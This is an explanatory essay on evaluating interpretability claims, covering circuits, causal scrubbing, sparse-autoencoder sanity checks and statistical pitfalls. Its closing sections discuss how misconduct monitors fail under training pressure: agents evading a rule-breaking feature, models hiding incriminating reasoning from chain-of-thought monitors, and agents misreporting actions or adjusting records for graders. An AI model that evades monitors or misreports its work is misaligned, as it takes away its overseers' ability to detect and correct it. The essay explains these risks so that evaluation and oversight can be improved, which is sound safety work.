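Removing a component may not change a system's output, even if that component normally produces it, because a backup can take over. A hospital with a generator keeps its lights on when the mains supply fails, so someone who tested the mains cable only by cutting it would conclude that the hospital didn't use it. If either of two components can produce a behaviour, removing one has no effect, but removing both stops it.

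In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three, the score gap between the names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Before the removal, some of these backup heads had behaved much like the three main ones, but others had done something else. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

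Backup components can also mislead an evaluator who patches from the altered run into the original one. In the invented example, a component that restores 80% of the effect when patched into the altered run might lower the original gap only from 4.0 to 3.5 when patched into the original run, if a second component still supplies the right information.

### A circuit from input to output

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. If a description fails a test, researchers have to revise it or divide the network differently.

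The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads. When it processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Others find the same position indirectly, using information that earlier heads have copied from the first "John" to the next word, "went".
2. At the final "to", four heads pick up this information from the second "John". They reduce the attention that the name-copying heads give to "John".
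3. The name-copying heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that directly affected it, then the heads that affected those, and so on towards the input. They also tested what each group of heads did. For example, when they simulated a name-copying head attending only to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

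The four heads in the second step could have been passing on the name "John" or its position. Wang and colleagues changed these two signals separately and found that both mattered, but position mattered more.

Patching every connection separately takes a lot of computing. Barez and colleagues describe a faster method, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to work out how small changes would affect the result. The estimates assume that effects grow in proportion to the change, so an evaluator should confirm the important ones by patching those connections.

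### Checking the circuit

Wang and colleagues first checked whether the circuit could do the task by itself. The full model had an average score gap of 3.56. They then replaced everything outside the circuit's heads with averages, except for the MLP blocks and some other parts, which they left unchanged. The resulting gap differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They call this check faithfulness.

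A smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well on that check, so the check can't detect missing parts. The researchers therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit were complete, the two should get worse by similar amounts. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tried random sets, whole groups such as the name-copying heads, and sets found by a search for the largest difference. The circuit passed with the first two, but the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, for some sets from the search, so the circuit was missing something important.

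Finally, the researchers checked whether every head belonged in the circuit. For each head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. This threshold is low, but it rules out heads that do nothing.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting which name is repeated, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the original sentences. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

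In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each part has few connections. One model has to close a list in Python code with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

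With simplified numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, while a flat list of that length gives 0.1. But a nested list of 20 tokens also gives 0.1, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The researchers found that the complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A prediction that also holds for the unmodified model is better evidence than an ablation, which might produce its effect by damaging the model.

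The method is currently impractical for leading models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and each circuit the researchers interpreted by hand took about a day's work. Gao and colleagues also consider replacement by averages an imperfect check, and think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit diagram usually comes with claims about what each part computes. Causal scrubbing, unlike removing everything outside the circuit, tests these claims. It swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the claims are true.

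In an example from Redwood Research, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D checks whether either condition holds, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. When the model processes 5, 6, 7, the tester can replace A's activation with the one from 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The tester can replace C's activation with one from any input. If A instead checked for numbers above 6, replacing its activation would change its result, and the model's performance would probably fall.

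The method works backwards from the output and makes as many permitted swaps as possible in the same run. The tester then calculates how much of the original performance remains.

Redwood Research tested hypotheses about how a small model judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. Hypotheses about which attention heads mattered and how some of them worked recovered 84% to 88% of the model's performance, and a more detailed hypothesis that combined them recovered 72%. These percentages are high partly because the 0% mark was the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on shuffled labels, where a confident model has a very high loss. A program that gave every sequence the same probability of being balanced would have had a lower loss than the model did in the test of the 72% hypothesis.

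The researchers also tested a common account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. The simple version of this account recovered only 35% of the performance, while a version that allowed the heads to match longer patterns and use more sources of information recovered 86%.

Evan Hubinger objected that causal scrubbing accepts the trivial explanation that the whole model matters. Redwood researchers replied that they were experimenting with a search that penalised larger explanations. They also required that an opponent could not greatly change the predictions by adding parts the explanation had left out.

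A size penalty can keep the trivial explanation, which uses the whole model, from getting the highest score. If the score is the share of performance recovered minus half the share of the model used, the trivial explanation gets 100% − 50% = 50%, while one that recovers 86% with a tenth of the model gets 81%. However, someone has to choose the weight of the penalty, and the researchers said their approach didn't address every concern. An evaluator can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the explanation's size next to the performance it recovers.

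A false explanation does not have to be large to pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that adds up a list of numbers and always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis says the program ignores this number, so the tester swaps it freely. Half the swaps change nothing and leave the error at 2, a quarter reduce it to 0, and a quarter raise it to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes. Checking the error on each list separately would show that the hypothesis is false.

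A reply to that post treats causal scrubbing as a way to derive a demanding prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test proves little, but a clear failure is hard to explain if the hypothesis is true. On this view, the low score for the simple account of induction heads is more informative than the higher score for the account that replaced it.

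One of the method's developers later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which led Redwood's team to stop working on interpretability within months. The developer doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model, and advises researchers to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models had held up quite well under the test.

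### Five dimensions of evidence

Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. The remainder could include the rare cases an evaluator is most worried about. They propose judging claims about mechanisms on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | One possible measure |
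|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | share of inputs on which changing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | agreement across random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | ablation, with other behaviours as controls |
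| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | accuracy in predicting the model with it, minus accuracy without it |

Their protocol has five steps:

1. Name the model, layers and behaviour, and build a set of tests with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or a probe.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
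4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all the results, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

The second and fifth steps are especially useful, because Barez and colleagues find that researchers often report selected examples and leave out simple baselines. But some of the proposed measures have loopholes. For example, the table's completeness measure ignores the direction of an effect. If an intervention raises the score by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, it counts as affecting 100% of them, although its average effect is zero.

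Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. Suppose the target behaviour is refusal, and switching off a component lowers the refusal score by 2.0, an arithmetic score by 1.5 and a translation score by 0.5. Its specificity is 2.0 / 4.0, or 50%. A tester who left out arithmetic would report 80%. Testers should therefore list the control behaviours in the first step, before anyone has seen the results.

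Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may suit some cases better, that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions is expensive. Studies with people are slow, and their results depend on who takes part, because an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability specialist may be useless to a doctor.

### Repairing a fault

An intervention can also correct a model's mistake. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes a model that predicts clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from a knee X-ray and uses them to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. If the model misses a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and have the model recompute the grade. Experts improved the model's readings by editing its predicted concepts in this way.

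The repair works because the designers made the grade depend only on the listed concepts. In an ordinary language model, information can reach the output by many routes that nobody has listed. The correction also fixes the grade for only one X-ray, because the part of the model that missed the spur is unchanged and may miss others.

Lee and colleagues warn that intervening on features in ordinary models often fails to fix problems because the interventions have inconsistent effects or also change other behaviour.

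*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence of both problems. It compares steering with putting an instruction in the prompt. In one test, responses had to meet one of five requirements, such as using only lowercase letters, containing no commas or ending with "Hope this helps!". The researchers found a steering direction for each requirement by comparing activations with and without the instruction, then applied it to new questions without the instruction.

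| Model | No intervention | Best steering method | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Results varied widely between the requirements, which the averages don't show. Steering worked best for lowercase text, but no steering method produced the exact closing sentence on any model. An evaluator who tested only lowercase text would have had a much better impression of steering.

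Steering also had side effects. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama's mathematical reasoning, an instruction cut its length by 29.6% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The steering method that shortened it most cut the length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell to 33.8%, so the steering direction seems to have affected more than length.

In some tests, steering did slightly better than an instruction. On tasks that required Qwen to use tools over several turns, the best steering method succeeded in 10.5% of 600 conversations and the instruction in 9.5%, a difference of six conversations. On two of the three models, one steering method was also 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than the instruction at recognising unsafe actions.

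In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a partial explanation for the gap. They found that an instruction in the prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and barely changes them at others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. They trained a method to imitate this pattern by choosing a different steering strength for each token. It did better than existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of the three benchmarks. This suggests that some steering failures come from applying the same strength at every token, even when the direction is useful.

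Based on these results, prompting is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to write in lowercase. But prompting can't replace steering as a test of a mechanism, because a prompt can change many internal states at once, and the evaluator can't tell which of them mattered. If steering along a supposed "lowercase" direction works on only some questions, the evaluator should limit any claim about the mechanism to those questions.

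### Comparing internal tools with the transcript

An evaluator also needs to know whether tools for reading a model's internals add anything to what a careful reader could infer from its text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt. For instance, if a model recommends an odd product, the system might remove a detail about the customer and see whether the recommendation changes. They asked AI agents to predict the results of such edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

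This is close to the last dimension Barez and colleagues proposed, with AI agents in place of people. The result counts against using these tools to explain everyday behaviour, where the cause is often visible in the prompt. The tools may still help when the cause is hidden, as natural language autoencoders did in the audit of the model trained to exploit reward-model biases. The result also covers only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show how much patching or ablation would have helped.

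Editing a prompt is also an intervention, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. If removing one sentence reverses the model's decision, the evaluator knows that the sentence influenced the decision. Patching can then show which components carried that influence to the output.

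## How evidence about mechanisms is misread

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional scenes. The analysis had checked many spots without correcting for the number of checks, so some matched by chance.

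*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, collects similar cases from AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, causal abstraction and heatmaps of important inputs have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing finding about a trained model is therefore weak evidence until the evaluator knows what the same method would find in an untrained one.

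### Thousands of tests at once

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has split the refund agent's activations into 20,000 features, and an evaluator wants to know which ones are more active before a forbidden tool call. The evaluator tests each feature and keeps those with a difference so large that luck would produce it only 0.1% of the time. Even if no feature has anything to do with breaking rules, about 20 will pass:

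expected false hits = 20,000 × 0.001 = 20

Someone looking for signs of guilt in the passages that activate these 20 features will probably find a few. Repeating the search at ten layers would give about 200 false hits. A report is therefore not very informative if it presents only the best feature and omits the number tried.

If 30 features pass, about 20 are probably flukes, but the evaluator can't tell which from the list. A stricter threshold could help. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. This keeps the chance of any false hits below 5%, but it can reject real features with modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false hits on the list, which suits a search that someone will follow up.

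The evaluator could also retest the 30 features on new conversations. The expected number of flukes that pass again is 0.02, so probably none of the 20 would. If the test detects a real feature 90% of the time, about nine of the ten real ones would pass. Retesting won't catch a flaw that both sets of conversations share, such as the angry customers.

Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the dead salmon study on BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They don't expect these weak correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests. A probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent, which calls for a different check.

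### Comparing a model with a random network

A probe can read sentiment from a network with random weights because the network still receives the words. The network assigns each word its own fixed list of random numbers, so "terrible" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. The probe can learn that this pattern usually means a bad review, although the network has learned nothing about reviews.

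The evaluator can allow for this by running the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the chance of a result this good from a random network is estimated as:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095.

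Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT with 100 random copies and 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves. But a comparison with guessing credits the model with information that was already in its input.

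They also tested whether a small model represents where places are in the world. The numbers representing the place names before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so those layers had added something to what the names supplied.

After a large search, no single feature could meet the Bonferroni threshold with 20 random copies, because p can never fall below 0.048. The evaluator can instead compare the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each random copy, which accounts for the size of the search. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search needs no new networks, but it only tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all, and the film reviews would pass that test.

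Saliency methods draw a heatmap over an image to show which parts mattered to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos recount a 2018 study in which many of these methods drew nearly the same heatmap after the researchers randomised all the network's weights. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often drew a similar picture. People find the outlines of objects meaningful, so the heatmaps looked sensible whether or not they had anything to do with the decision.

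### Good scores for features that nobody learned

Researchers often score a sparse autoencoder by how well a model can predict, from a written description of each feature, where that feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In many settings, the two sets of features got similar scores, especially in the larger models.

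When Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance. This fits the explanation that the features of random networks mostly reflect which word is present. They also found a difference that the scores did not show. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

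In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values; in another, they had to stay close to those values; in a third, the part that decides when each feature is active was random. The fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and the restricted ones 0.87. On a test of changing one fact in the model without disturbing others, the trained ones scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.73.

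The second version is only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at a right angle to any given concept. Training can still bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with the concept without breaking the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So the version's good scores don't show that learning is unnecessary, though they do show that such scores are a poor measure of how much an autoencoder has learned.

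Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variation. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them the most common ones. This is a problem for safety work, which often looks for something rare. An autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations well and have no feature for deception, even if the model represents it.

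### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A pollster who surveys 1,000 voters reports a margin of error because another 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. Similarly, a researcher who finds a circuit using 500 prompts might have found a different one with other prompts or another random seed.

Under the proposal, the researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to score a wrong answer. A question might be "What will the model output if we switch off this head?" The error of an explanation e is then:

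error(e) = average, over the questions, of the gap between the network's answer and the answer e predicts

The researcher reports this error, how much the result varies, and which rival explanations the proposed one outperforms. Someone can still rig the comparison by including only a few weak rivals, but a reader who sees the list can object.

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by whether they are useful, for example in detecting misbehaviour. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but point out that a usefulness score can also be spurious if it isn't compared with a random control. They exempt exploratory work, which aims to find ideas to test later. That would include the early stages of Anthropic's investigation of the Russian replies.

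### Features that change from run to run

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

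Autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features when the model had 160 million parameters, and 30% when it was Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were four times as large. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so being easy to interpret doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another autoencoder.

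Variation between autoencoders matters most when an evaluator reports that something is missing. Suppose a feature for concealment has a 40% chance of appearing in any one autoencoder. An evaluator who trains one and finds no such feature has learned little. With five independent runs, the feature would appear at least once 92% of the time.

The runs have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They learned from Google DeepMind that all the autoencoders used had started from the same random seed, which probably explains some of the agreement.

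The training text also matters. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, studied refusals in a small chat model. They used difference-in-means on harmful and harmless instructions to find a refusal direction. They then trained one autoencoder on web text and another on chat conversations, and tested how well each could reconstruct that direction from its features.

The study tested which training text lets an autoencoder find a model's refusal feature. One feature from the autoencoder trained on chat data did about as well as 32 from the one trained on web text. Removing that feature's direction from the model's activations also bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the original refusal direction. Lee and colleagues instead describe the study as one in which a refusal feature found in chat data failed on web text. An evaluator with only the web-text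 autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no simple representation of refusal. The study covers one small model and one autoencoder per dataset, so part of the difference could be due to the random seed.

Later work has made the instability easier to understand and partly reduced it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, autoencoder size and matching rule all differ. Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap in smaller autoencoders.

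Most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Switching off the unstable ones hardly affected either, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments much more often.

Taken together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't pure noise. Only the way the autoencoder divided up that region changed. An evaluator who needs a reproducible result could report the region as a whole instead of its individual features.

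Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief training, the new autoencoder consisted mostly of stable features and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This is an improvement, but they tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and it requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

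More training data also makes features more reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design, 2% of features closely matched the larger run's after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the larger run's at 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

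An evaluator can also misread a stable feature. If every forbidden call in the data follows an angry message, 50 autoencoders may all learn the same anger feature, and the evaluator may mistake it for a sign of rule-breaking.

### Several mechanisms that fit the same evidence

The equation x + y = 10 doesn't determine x, however precisely someone measures the sum. Statisticians say x is not identifiable from the sum. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation answers the researcher's chosen questions as well.

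Méloux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny logic circuit. Two parts, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A common test of a proposed circuit sets every part outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays right. The circuit containing only A passes, because A still carries the value of X to the output. The circuit containing only B passes for the same reason, as does the circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because the A-only and B-only circuits are the same size.

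Forcing one part to a value it wouldn't normally have does distinguish them.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the first two columns, but only the last matches all four. More ordinary inputs would never have revealed this, since X has no other values. If an evaluator hasn't run the forced tests, the accurate report is that either part is enough, without singling out A.

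Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in different ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

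The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons did, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps when they swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

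As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in these experiments had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts may exaggerate the problem. Many of the explanations probably differ only slightly, for example by one neuron that contributes little, and someone who just wants to predict the network's output could use any of them. The networks are also far smaller than language models, where nobody can list all the circuits. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so they see no sign that size alone removes the problem. An evaluator of a language model can't expect to rule out every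 rival circuit, but can at least search for a second one that passes the same tests. Finding one would show that the first is only one of several possible explanations.

### Labels that say more than the data

Suppose researchers ask a model trivia questions and tell it to lie half the time. They find a direction in the activations that separates the lies from the true answers, and they call it "deception". The experiment supports only a narrower description, such as "separates instructed lies from true answers to trivia questions", because the direction might instead track false statements or the instruction to lie.

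Three further cases would help to choose between these readings. An honest mistake is false, but the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. A character in a story may lie to another character while the model deceives no one. A true statement can also deceive, as when an agent that has deleted a customer's file says that it "can't find" the file. A direction that tracks deception by the model should be active in the last case and inactive in the first two. Measuring one thing and making a claim about another is an error that more data of the same kind won't fix, and Méloux and colleagues count it as a separate type.

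In the web-text autoencoder from the refusal study, for example, Kissane and colleagues picked out the feature closest to the refusal direction. Someone who knew only that might have labelled it "refusal". But the researchers read the passages that activated it and found that it often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so they describe it as probably meaning "referring to harm". A refusal monitor built on this feature might flag a history lesson and miss a refusal to give medical advice.

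Steering doesn't necessarily show what a direction means either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several refusal-related directions that point different ways in the activations. Steering along any of them made the model refuse more often, including on harmless requests. The directions differed mostly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy, asking for missing information or changing the subject. A test that counts only refusals would label all these directions the same.

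Even the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe an imaginary neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it in practice. Anyone who labels a feature should therefore also look at passages that activate it weakly and passages that fit the label but don't activate it.

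Testing a label on other data is a more direct check. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested features for "answerability", a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered. They used a range of datasets, including some they built. Korznikov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that autoencoder features generalise poorly.

Overstated labels can create the false confidence that Barez and colleagues warn about. If a dashboard shows a low score for "deception", a manager may decide that nobody needs to read the agent's logs. If the same score were labelled "resembles instructed lies about trivia", the manager would probably still have someone read them. Even when the label is correct, most alarms can be false if the behaviour has a low base rate.

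### A checklist

Suppose an evaluator reports that a feature activates when the refund agent is about to break a rule. These five checks cover the errors above.

| Check | What the evaluator does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Random-network control | repeats the whole search on copies with random weights | structure that comes from the words or from luck |
| Rival hypothesis | names another explanation, such as angry customers, and tests a case where the two differ | several explanations that fit the same evidence |
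| New data | tests the chosen feature on another company's conversations | chance hits and features tied to one kind of text |
| Repeated runs | trains the autoencoder again from different random seeds and reports how often the feature returns | features that depend on the starting numbers |
| Prediction made before the test | writes down the expected result, and the result that would refute the claim | labels that someone adjusts to fit the results |

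The checks overlap, but none replaces the others. For example, an anger feature would pass the repeated runs but fail the test with a rival hypothesis. A feature that responds to the word "refund" might predict rule-breaking at one company but not at another.

Some checks need little computing. Méloux and colleagues note that several kinds of random control take a single run of the model or less, and that an evaluator can reuse saved activations to estimate how much a result varies. Retraining autoencoders takes more. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip to train each autoencoder, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so five runs would take about 60 hours.

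An evaluator who can't train the autoencoder several times should make a narrower claim. They can still report that one feature detects rule-breaking if it works on new data, even if another autoencoder would never have found it. They would need the repeated runs to report that the agent has no feature for concealing its actions.

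## How process measures lose their value when they become targets

A feature that passes all five checks can still stop predicting rule-breaking once the developer uses it in training. Suppose the feature activates before the refund agent breaks a rule, and the developer penalises the agent each time the feature activates. The agent may learn to follow the rules, or it may learn to break them without activating the feature, which would reduce the penalties just as fast.

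A score that tracked a sound process can stop tracking it when a developer trains a model on the score or uses it to choose between models. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. An agent can also make the evidence unreliable by adjusting the record of its work to suit the grader it expects.

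### Training on the measure

In a hypothetical example, a model grader passes 60% of a model's reasoning traces, and experts who read the same traces find 58% sound. The developer then rewards the model for traces the grader passes. After training, the grader passes 90% and the experts find 66% sound. The share of sound traces has risen by 8 points, but the grader's pass rate now exceeds that share by 24 points instead of 2.

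The loss is more serious when the measure is meant to catch misconduct. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that rewarding traces for good behaviour could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. The company's earlier research had shown that this can happen. The same reasoning applies to probes and features.

Training can also affect the trace indirectly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and co-authors point out that the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the traces too. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that in two settings, traces became less revealing even when the reward covered only the task, and even less revealing when it included a monitor's verdict.

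OpenAI's policy is not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a reader of the traces can detect misbehaviour), though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model had mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader had marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so this would involve 15 runs in a million. (Redwood's post gives 150 because of a multiplication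 error.) If it were trained on a large enough scale, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its score on a general monitorability test. Redwood guesses there is a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

### Choosing the version with the best score

A developer can spoil a measure without training on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and each would score 70 on a perfect test of its reasoning. The actual test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Some versions will be lucky, and the company will pick the luckiest:

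expected excess of the best score = σ × m(n) = 2 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 points

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen version will score about 73.7 on average, although it is no better than the others.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
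| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Real versions do differ, so the winner's lead isn't all luck. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of 20 scores will be about 4.2 points above the average. Of that lead, 1² / (1² + 2²), or 20%, reflects true quality, so the winner is only about 0.8 points better than average.

The company can correct for this by giving the chosen version a fresh test and reporting only that result. If it retests the top three and reports the best new score, it is selecting again, and if the three are equally good, the reported score will be about 1.7 points too high. The fresh test also needs a different grader, because if the original one gives long traces higher scores, the company has probably picked a version that writes them.

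Selection can build up over several rounds of development. Korbak and colleagues warn that developers who read traces to find and repair flaws in their training environments may put "evolutionary pressure" on traces across training runs. For example, a developer might keep repairing the environments until the monitor detects no more cheating, either because the cheating has stopped or because what remains doesn't show in the traces.

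### Records that agents change

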